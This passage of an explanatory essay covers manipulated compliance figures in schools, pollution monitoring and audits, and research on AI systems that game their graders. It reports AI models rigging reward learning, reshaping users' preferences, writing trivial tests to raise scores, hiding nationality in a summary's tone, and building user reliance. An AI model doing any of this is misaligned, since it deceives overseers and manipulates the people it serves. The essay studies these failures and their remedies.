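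The NAEP mapping also shows the change. In 2022, two of Oklahoma's four standards (for reading and mathematics in fourth and eighth grade) were at NAEP's Proficient level. In NCES's *2024 preliminary findings*, all four were at Basic. That doesn't prove the new standards were wrong, because NAEP's Proficient level means solid performance on challenging material, not what a state expects of an average student in that grade. NCES repeatedly says that states need not copy it.

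### Telling a correction from a dilution

Kansas and Illinois also adopted new cut scores in 2025. Officials there argued that the old cut scores had wrongly classified some students as below proficient. This is a reasonable argument for lowering a standard. For example, relaxing a driving test that required a racing driver's skill would be a correction.

The two states' old bars were high. In the NCES figures for 2022, Kansas had the highest bar in the country for eighth-grade reading, equivalent to 287 on NAEP, and Illinois was second with 285. In fourth-grade reading, Illinois was at 237 and Kansas, at 226, was nearer the middle. But a bar that is stricter than other states' isn't necessarily too strict, since theirs may be too low.

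The key factor is how well the students who score between the old and new passing scores do later. Suppose 100 students take a test and a state lowers its passing score from 70 to 60. Of the 40 students who score below 60, 4 are ready for the next year's work. Of the 40 who score 70 or more, 36 are ready. The other 20 score from 60 to 69, and the table shows two possibilities for them.

| Students on 60 to 69 who are ready | Students misclassified with the bar at 70 | Students misclassified with the bar at 60 | Change in proficiency rate |
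|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 24 | 12 | 40% to 60% |
| 4 of 20 | 12 | 24 | 40% to 60% |

The proficiency rate rises by the same amount in both cases, but the lower bar halves the number of mistakes in one and doubles it in the other. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, lowering the bar is a correction when more than half of the students in between are ready. More generally, it is a correction when

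share who are ready > a ÷ (a + b)

where a is the harm of passing a student who isn't ready and b is the harm of failing one who is. If wrongly passing a student is three times as bad, at least three quarters of them need to be ready. The same evidence could therefore justify a lower bar in reading, where the harm may be a missed term of extra help, but not in a driving test.

A state can get this evidence without waiting years by looking up how students who scored between the two bars several years ago did in harder courses and, for some, in college. It does have to allow for the effect of the label, because schools may have given extra help to students below the old bar, and those students may have done well because of it. Comparing students who scored just above the old bar with those just below it would give some idea of how much difference the label made.

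It would also help to know whether officials chose the evidence before they saw how it would affect the proficiency rate, and whether they would have raised the standard if the evidence had supported doing so. Publishing the results under both standards for at least one year, which Oklahoma had the data to do, would keep people from mistaking the change for progress, though it wouldn't settle which standard is right.

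### Systems that learn their standard from people

A state can change its standard by a vote, and an AI system may be able to change its own by influencing the people who teach it. Engineers often find it hard to write down exactly what they want a system to do, so they have it learn a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, from people's answers or ratings. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn this rule while already trying to score well by it.

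The main example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and will accept the answer of whichever parent they ask first. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". How much the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what each parent would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
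|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Either career, each parent independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the learner's own choices change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In the bottom row, a child who knows what each parent will say chooses the career by choosing the parent. Armstrong and colleagues write the condition for a process to be unriggable as

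Σ_h P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

Here π is the learner's policy (its way of choosing actions), h is a possible history of actions and answers, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions the learner might have learned after h.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle which reward function is right, and the learner can only discover them. With μ for a way the world might be and R for a reward function, the condition is

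P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

The learner's actions can change what it knows about the world, P(μ | h), but not which reward function is right in each possible world, P(R | μ). The top row meets this condition because the parents agree, so asking either one reveals the same fact. The middle row doesn't, because the parents disagree and the right career depends on which one the child asks.

A riggable process can lead a learner to make choices that are worse by every standard it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother takes 1 off the child's score whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks her, because her answer leads to the easier standard, under which the child scores 10 − 1 = 9 rather than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

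An unriggable process can still have problems. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a system plays chess as white or black, and the system gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its side loses instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the system chooses to be rewarded for losing and then plays to lose.

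Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple learners on a small grid, where a learner could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step took 0.1 off the score. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the learner treated the two careers as equally likely, so the money was worth 5 to it on average. If it asked, it could score at most 0.7. It learned to take the money without asking, which scored 4.9 by its own estimate and −0.1 by the standard its parents would have given. A testing office that expects its inspectors to want a stricter cut-off can gain in the same way by not asking them.

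The proposed remedy is to have the system learn what people would have said if it had behaved in some fixed, default way. A system told to follow the instructions that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now could write those instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its task is instead to follow the instructions the person would have written if nobody had switched it on. The equivalent for a school test would be the cut-off that a commission would have chosen without seeing the results.

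This remedy requires somebody to work out what people would have said, and to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely in advance. It also makes the standard harder to correct because, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, a learning process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. Even a standard that can't be rigged doesn't protect people from the system. A system with a permanently fixed reward for each tax form that arrives on time can still gain by frightening people into sending in blank forms.

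### When people's own standards change

The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example takes the parents' opinions as given. In practice, an AI system may also change what people want, as the simulated recommenders did, and then score well by the new standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is a person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same person can score the same action differently as θ changes.

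In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Even if the assistant has done nothing to change her mind, it isn't obvious which request it should follow.

Suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfied her more than constant encouragement to eat better. She goes on eating badly and is truly content, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start. Her diet now meets her standard because the assistant has lowered that standard, as Oklahoma did with its cut scores.

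A numerical example shows when this raises the total score. At each step, a system can either expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, while doing nothing scores 10. But exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100.

| Steps | Doing nothing | Exposing Bob, scored by what he wants at each step | Exposing Bob, scored by what he wanted at the start |
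|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

If Bob's preferences at each step decide the score, exposing him is the better strategy from three steps onwards. A stronger first objection only delays this, to the thirteenth step if it is −1,000 instead of −100. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob could exaggerate his objection to protect himself, the later Bob could also exaggerate his enthusiasm, and neither set of numbers would mean much.

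Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it fails in other cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing in conspiracies and will turn him back if he starts to change his mind. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the first session could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Relearning preferences periodically may not help, because a person the system has kept in the same state of mind will give the same answers.

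The original preferences can even be a reason to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. By that standard, his assistant should push him into poetry. He becomes a poet, hates it, and scores each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

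Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment should count, and find flaws in all of them.

| Whose judgment counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing the person can pay, as it did with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing Bob pays even with a single step |
| The person's at the start | The system can lock people into their old preferences or, as with Derek, make them miserable |
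| The one the person would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help people to improve on how they would have developed anyway, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
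| One that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change people for the worse |
| All the judgments the person might come to hold, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles judging by the person's final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. So a chatbot can get a higher rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Looking only one step ahead has the opposite weakness to the one in Bob's case. Clickbait gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks further ahead has more reason to avoid it.

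These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. The examples prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. The researchers also assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences will change. Real systems would have to estimate this, which makes the problem harder.

You also can't tell from the scores whether an influence is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. After the first nudge, she has more energy and is glad of the next one. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob, but a rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. Likewise, the proficiency rate rose from 40% to 60%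 whether lowering the bar corrected the standard or diluted it.

The last rule in the table is the most cautious. It would have stopped the system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would also stop the trainer from getting Diana off the couch, because Diana objects when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system can't do anything this rule allows, its developers may need to reconsider building it.

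## When a high compliance figure is evidence of compliance

An outsider who sees only a high compliance rate can't tell whether it is real or manufactured. The rate can still be informative, depending on how much more likely it would be if people really complied than if they didn't.

Suppose that, before seeing any results, an outsider thinks it equally likely that most candidates in a town drive safely and that most don't. If most do, there is a 0.8 chance that the test office will report a high pass rate. If most don't, somebody has to manufacture a high rate, and the chance of that depends on how easy it is. If the chance is 0.6, a high rate raises the probability that most candidates drive safely to

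0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57

which is barely more than the 0.5 the outsider started with. If manufacture would produce a high rate with a chance of only 0.1, the probability rises to 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.89.

The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after seeing the figure = odds before × (chance of the figure if people comply ÷ chance of the figure if they don't)

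Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. In the table, the chance of a high figure under real compliance is always 0.8.

| Chance of a high figure without real compliance | Likelihood ratio | Probability of real compliance, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.67 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

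In the top row, the figure is no evidence of compliance, even though an honest office would probably have reported the same one. A higher figure isn't always better evidence. If good driving would produce a pass rate above 99% only 5% of the time, and manufacture would produce one 30% of the time, then seeing such a rate lowers the probability of good driving from 0.5 to 0.14.

An outsider who can't make manufacture harder can look for a test that manufactured figures tend to fail. If 90% of genuine figures would pass a test but only 30% of manufactured ones, passing it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying this by the weak ratio of 1.33 above gives 4, which raises the probability from 0.57 to 0.80. The multiplication is valid only if the test can go wrong independently of the figure. For example, checking a pass rate against the office's own logbooks adds little if the same clerk filled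 in both.

### A second measure with no stakes attached

One way to check a high compliance figure is to compare it with another measure of the same conduct that nobody gains by improving. Researchers did this when they compared state test results with results from a national test. The method worked unusually well for air pollution in China.

Local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting targets, and cleaner air became an important one. But local environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings themselves and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A new system then began sending the readings to the central government in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares the readings from 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities just before and just after the exact date of the change, a method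 called regression discontinuity. It looks mainly at PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so an abrupt change in the readings would suggest that people had been interfering with them.

Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after automation. Neither the weather nor satellite readings of haze over the same places changed abruptly. Cities had some freedom to choose their date and might have picked a season that hid the change. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline.

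The data for the other pollutants fit the same explanation. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little reason to falsify the other readings. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change.

The jump was positive and statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities for which the researchers could estimate it separately. Some of the other 41 may also have under-reported, because the estimate for a single city is imprecise. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, where honest figures would have looked worst. An outsider could reasonably start out more doubtful of a good figure from such a city.

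A second measure can mislead when it covers something slightly different. The satellites measure how much sunlight particles block in the whole column of air above a city. This makes them good at showing that nothing changed on a particular day, but much worse at showing what one station should have read. Two measures can also differ without any manipulation, as with the state and national school tests.

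The comparison also has to continue after a reform. Local governments ran the automated stations until 2016, and some staff sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. The central government then handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities responded by giving other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had awarded its firm such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

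After such a contract, reported pollution fell while satellite readings stayed the same. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that these arrangements undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities concerned. Officials also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Someone who knew only that independent firms now ran automatic monitors would have trusted the new figures too much.

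### Cheating teachers and the Chicago retest

Another test is to check again without giving anyone the chance to prepare. A driving examiner could retest some of the people who passed, without notice and on unfamiliar roads. Chicago's public schools did something similar in 2002, after two economists identified suspicious classrooms.

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, had the answers that Chicago pupils gave to every question on a multiple-choice test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for teachers or administrators who had changed pupils' answer sheets or otherwise given them answers. One sign was a large gain that disappeared the next year. They ranked classrooms by their average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

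score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A classroom ranked 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores 1.81. A talented teacher's class might fall only from 0.95 to 0.50, because pupils keep what they have learned, and would score 1.15.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. The researchers predicted each pupil's answers from past and later test scores and from background, then combined four measures:

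- the least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions
- how closely answers agreed across the class
- whether this agreement was concentrated on a few questions
- whether pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

If fifteen pupils in a weak class all give the same correct answers to the last five questions, which are usually the hardest, somebody has probably helped them.

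Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt relied on how often they appeared together. In most classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated. If they were completely unrelated, about 2.5 of every 1,000 classroom results would be in the top 5% on both, but in Chicago at least 11 were. From this kind of excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4–5% of classrooms each year, or 3.4% to 5.6% depending on the cutoffs they used.

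Cheating also increased when the stakes rose. From 1996, schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading went on probation, and pupils in some grades had to pass the test to move up. Cheating increased in low-achieving classrooms, which were most at risk under these rules, but not in high-achieving ones.

The researchers tested how often their method made mistakes by altering real answer sheets on a computer. The method wrongly flagged 2% of classes when they simulated a good teacher who helped half the students answer six more questions correctly. It flagged more than 50% when they simulated a crude cheat who produced the same gain. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 25. If one in ten classrooms with such gains had cheated, a flag would raise the probability of cheating from 10% to about 74%. The absence of a flag would lower it only to about 5%,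 because the method misses many cheats. For example, it flagged just 4% of classes when the simulated teacher changed three answers for a quarter of the students.

The schools' chief executive then invited the researchers to help choose classrooms for a retest, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002). Specially trained staff gave 117 classrooms a different version of the test three to four weeks after the first, and guarded the answer sheets closely. Of these, 76 were under suspicion and 41 were included for comparison. The table shows average results in reading, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

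| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| No unusual gain, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading or mathematics) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The comparison classrooms made it possible to rule out two other explanations for the loss of 16 points. Pupils might have made less effort because staff told them that the retest wouldn't affect them, and unusually high scores tend to fall back anyway. But the comparison classrooms, which had large gains and ordinary answers, kept their gains.

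The original gains in mathematics were a poor guide to cheating. Classrooms with suspicious answers had gained 30.0 points and those with ordinary answers 28.8. On the retest, the suspicious group lost 10.7 points and the other group 3.3. The suspicious group still had an above-average gain, probably because it included some good teachers as well as cheats.

The schools opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Jacob and Levitt had estimated that cheating occurred in about 200 classrooms each year, but the budget allowed for at most 120 retests. In a few cases principals and parents refused the retest, and if people with something to hide are more likely to refuse, the retested classrooms will look better than the rest.

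A recheck also misses whatever the original test missed. If a teacher had spent the year drilling pupils in this test's style of question, the pupils would have kept their whole gain in scores, because the retest was another version of the same exam.

### Results bunched just above the cut-off

Some manipulation leaves a trace in the scores. Suppose about 100 candidates get each mark from 60 to 80, except that only 60 each get 68 and 69, and 140 each get 70 and 71. If the cut-off is 70, examiners have probably raised the marks of about 80 candidates to reach it. The altered ambulance response times in England showed up this way.

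New York's high schools used to mark their own pupils' exit exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that schools systematically manipulated scores just below important cut-offs until reforms ended the practice. Teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs, according to the abstract in University of Michigan's *Jacob on Educational Test Score Manipulation in NBER Working Paper* (2016). Inflating a score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses.

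Chinese cities also had a cut-off to aim for, a pollution index of 100. A day at or below it counted as a "blue sky day", and from 2003 a city had to reach that standard on at least 80% of days to qualify for a national award. The requirement rose to 85% in 2007, as *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* explains. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) examined daily readings from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious break at the cut-off in about half the cities.

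But a smooth distribution is weak evidence of honesty, because bunching appears only when people alter results near the line. If a city takes 20 points off its index every day, every day from 101 to 120 becomes a blue sky day, and the whole distribution shifts down without a break. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that under-reporting in China was more general than the break at 100 could show.

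Accurate results can also bunch near a cut-off. If a delivery company fits its vans with speed limiters set to the legal maximum, their recorded speeds will bunch just below it, and every reading will be correct. Bunching shows that the cut-off affects the results, but not whether it affected the driving or the record.

### Watched and unwatched days

The last test compares how people behave when the grader is measuring them with how they behave when it isn't, as researchers did with the hospital staff who cleaned their hands more often near an auditor. This requires some way to observe people when the grader isn't measuring them.

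Many American air monitors measure particles only one day in six, to save money, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. If monitoring shows that a county's air is too dirty, the county's factories face stricter rules and its government can lose highway funding. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these monitors. A six-day cycle doesn't line up with the week, the weather or much else that affects pollution, so a difference that follows the cycle is hard to explain except as a response to monitoring.

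Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days and about the same on each of the other five days in the six-day schedule. The same schedule made no difference around sites that measured every day or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, the gap disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on those days rather than moving it to the others.

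If ground-level pollution follows the same pattern, a monitor with a 1.6% gap understates the six-day average by only about 1.3%. But the gap was largest where it could change whether a county appeared to comply. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when recent levels were far below it. With a 7% gap, a recorded average of 14.5 would correspond to a true average of about 15.3, which is over the limit.

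Local governments may have helped coordinate the cutbacks. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings and ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. The warnings may have been justified, but their timing made the official record look cleaner than the air usually was.

This test assumes that the grader keeps to its schedule, because comparing scheduled with unscheduled days would overlook a bad day that is missing from the record. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looks for local governments that switch a monitor off when they expect dirty air. It checks whether shutdowns coincide with air quality alerts, which reflect the governments' own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it finds clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

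The comparison also shows no difference when people always comply or always cheat. Zou estimates the difference between days, and he notes that a permanent fall in pollution after monitoring begins could be real compliance.

### When people comply because the grader changed them

All of these tests measure the gap between the compliance figure and what people do. Sometimes there is no gap, but people do what the grader measures only because it has narrowed their options or changed what they want.

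Suppose two councils ban lawn watering, and 60% of households in each obey. One council then disconnects every outdoor tap. The other leaves the taps connected and uses an AI system to send each household the messages most likely to make it dislike green lawns. After a year, both report 98% compliance. Water meter readings match the figure, surprise visits find dry lawns, and nobody waters at night. Whether this counts as compliance depends partly on how the word is defined, but the answer affects what anyone can infer from the figure.

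One can argue that the rise is compliance, not manufactured, because the ban was meant to save water, more people are doing so, and the reservoir is fuller. Ordinary enforcement also works by changing people's options and wishes. Fines make breaking a rule less attractive, locks make it harder, and a good driving instructor teaches pupils not to want to overtake on a bend. If compliance had to be free of all such influence, hardly any rule would ever have achieved it. A definition that depended on what people would have wanted without any influence would also be impossible to apply, because nobody can observe that.

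The opposing view is that complying with a rule means following it when one could have broken it. A household without an outdoor tap complies with a watering ban only in the sense that a prisoner complies with a curfew. The distinction matters when people use the compliance rate to judge more than whether lawns were watered, such as whether households accept the ban or will keep to it once their taps are back. Households without taps would have a rate of about 98% whether they accepted the ban or hated it. The likelihood ratio for acceptance is 1, so the rate is no evidence of acceptance.

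If a council has disconnected residents' taps during a watering ban, much of the disagreement over its compliance rate goes away once it specifies what it is claiming. The rate is excellent evidence that the lawns are dry, but it is no evidence that residents agree with the ban. The council could find out more by reconnecting the taps in a few randomly chosen streets.

Cases where the messages changed people's wishes are harder to judge, because the households that received them now accept the ban and would probably keep to it if the messages stopped. The objection is that the council produced the approval it now cites in the ban's favour. Comparing these households with others that received no messages would show how much the messages changed people, but not whether changing them that way was acceptable. Asking the households wouldn't settle that either, because people can approve of a bad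 change afterwards, as Bob did when a system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, or object to a good one beforehand, as Diana did before her AI trainer got her off the couch.

The likelihood argument gives a partial answer. If the messages would have won people over just as easily to a pointless ban, their approval is no evidence that this ban is good. Accurate information about the reservoir is different, because it would have persuaded fewer people if the reservoir had been full. Approval that depends on the facts in this way is still some evidence that the ban is good, even though the council brought it about. But the argument only covers what the approval is worth as evidence, not whether the result is compliance. Someone who accepts it could still call the result compliance if they think that only saving the water mattered, or refuse to if they think that people should decide for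 themselves what to want.

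## Designing graders that do not profit from changing people

A compliance figure needs less checking if nobody who produced it could gain by manufacturing it. Designers can remove the grader's stake in the result, change what training rewards an AI grader for, or reduce what people gain by gaming their grades. Each remedy leaves part of the problem unsolved, and a grader with nothing to gain can still change the people it grades.

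### Who chooses the auditor

The most direct way to remove a grader's stake is to let somebody else set the standard. A national passing score would have removed the American states' conflict of interest under No Child Left Behind, though schools would still have gained by drilling students for the test.

Who chooses the auditor matters too, because whoever hires an auditor can replace one who reports bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when the audited party can no longer choose its auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private firm for a yearly audit. The firm was supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit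 of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

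The colleges also rechecked some plants that still hired their own auditors, and those auditors had not been told that this might happen. The table combines the study's estimates for all pollutants.

| Who chose the auditor | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| The researchers, at random | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

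The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The reported compliance rate was nearly 18 percentage points lower, so anyone who saw only the auditors' reports would have thought that pollution control had got worse.

Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of readings for airborne particles as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. In the rechecks, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit, compared with 7% in the audits. False reporting continued on a smaller scale under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants that hadn't hired them, so better auditors can't explain the change.

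About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Some of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of them far above the limit, so the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Those plants had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

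The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe a randomly chosen auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped in its own right. The researchers estimate a cost of about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, benefits of $7,300.

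Plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. Two years may also be too short for people to find a way around the reform, such as getting the colleges to collude. Chinese cities found one by giving other contracts to the firms that ran their pollution monitors.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules in August that require random assignment of auditors. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, so it is unclear whether plants will still pay their auditors directly. The rules also still list audits that a project's owner assigns, which seems inconsistent with random assignment. If an auditor and a government official submit conflicting reports, the official's is final, which protects against a dishonest auditor but not a dishonest official. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*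 argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Rewarding only the next step

An AI grader has no pay to adjust, so designers have to change what its training rewards. Myopic training credits each action only with its immediate result, which removes the reward for changing people or the standard to get better scores later.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a language model that could influence the standard it was graded by. The model received a programming problem, wrote tests for a solution and then wrote the solution itself. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The solution's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Suppose the scores were as follows.

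| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the total score, so it favours easy tests. Myopic training bases the reward for writing the test on the first score alone, which is the same for both kinds of test.

In the experiment, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its scores rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The myopically trained model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs. A developer who compared only the training scores would have chosen the wrong method.

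A system that looks only one step ahead may be of little use for long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add an approval score, in which an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later on:

reward for a step = immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of the step's future value

A second experiment shows why the overseer has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turned out. A model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for a teacher who was English than for one who was Welsh. Myopic training prevented this, but the encoding returned when the researchers based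 the approval score on the decision that a frozen copy of the model reached from each summary.

Myopic training doesn't prevent tricks that earn a reward immediately. A chatbot that flatters its user gets a better rating for that same answer, and the programming model could still write a program that just listed the expected answers to its tests. Myopic training also reduces performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that its overseers fail to recognise as good. For that reason the researchers did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They meant it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check. Developers also have to make sure that training really is myopic. The Q-learning systems described earlier showed that setting future rewards to zero isn't enough.

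### How short the horizon has to be

Many systems deal with the same person repeatedly, so designers need to know how long a relationship can last before the system benefits from changing that person. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works this out for an AI adviser that can only talk. In this model, reliance is the share of decisions in which the user follows the adviser's recommendation. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, and users who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more.

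In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, building reliance costs 0.1 of approval now. Starting from zero, it raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Each round counts for 95% as much as the one before. The later gain from doing this in the first round is therefore

- in a 15-round session: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.097
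- in a 16-round session: 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁵) = 0.102

If reliance returns to zero after each session, the best strategy never builds it in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round one. The gain from building reliance is less than the 0.1 penalty in the shorter session and more in the longer one.

The exact limit depends on numbers Oberman chose for illustration, and a real designer would have to estimate the real values and leave a wide margin. The result also assumes that resetting the adviser's memory resets the user's reliance on it, but people may keep trusting it out of habit. A reset also doesn't undo anything the user has already done on the adviser's recommendation.

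A firm limit on reliance restricts how much control the user can lose from then on, but if the limit leaves room for reliance to grow, the adviser still gains by building reliance up to it. A safety check at launch neither restricts this loss nor removes the adviser's incentive. The user relies on the adviser very little at launch, so no single message can have much effect, and every message passes the check while reliance grows.

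### Giving no credit for changing people

Designers can also let a system plan far ahead but give it no credit for one particular route to a high score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The robot can clear the way by pushing that person into the river, which earns no reward in itself.

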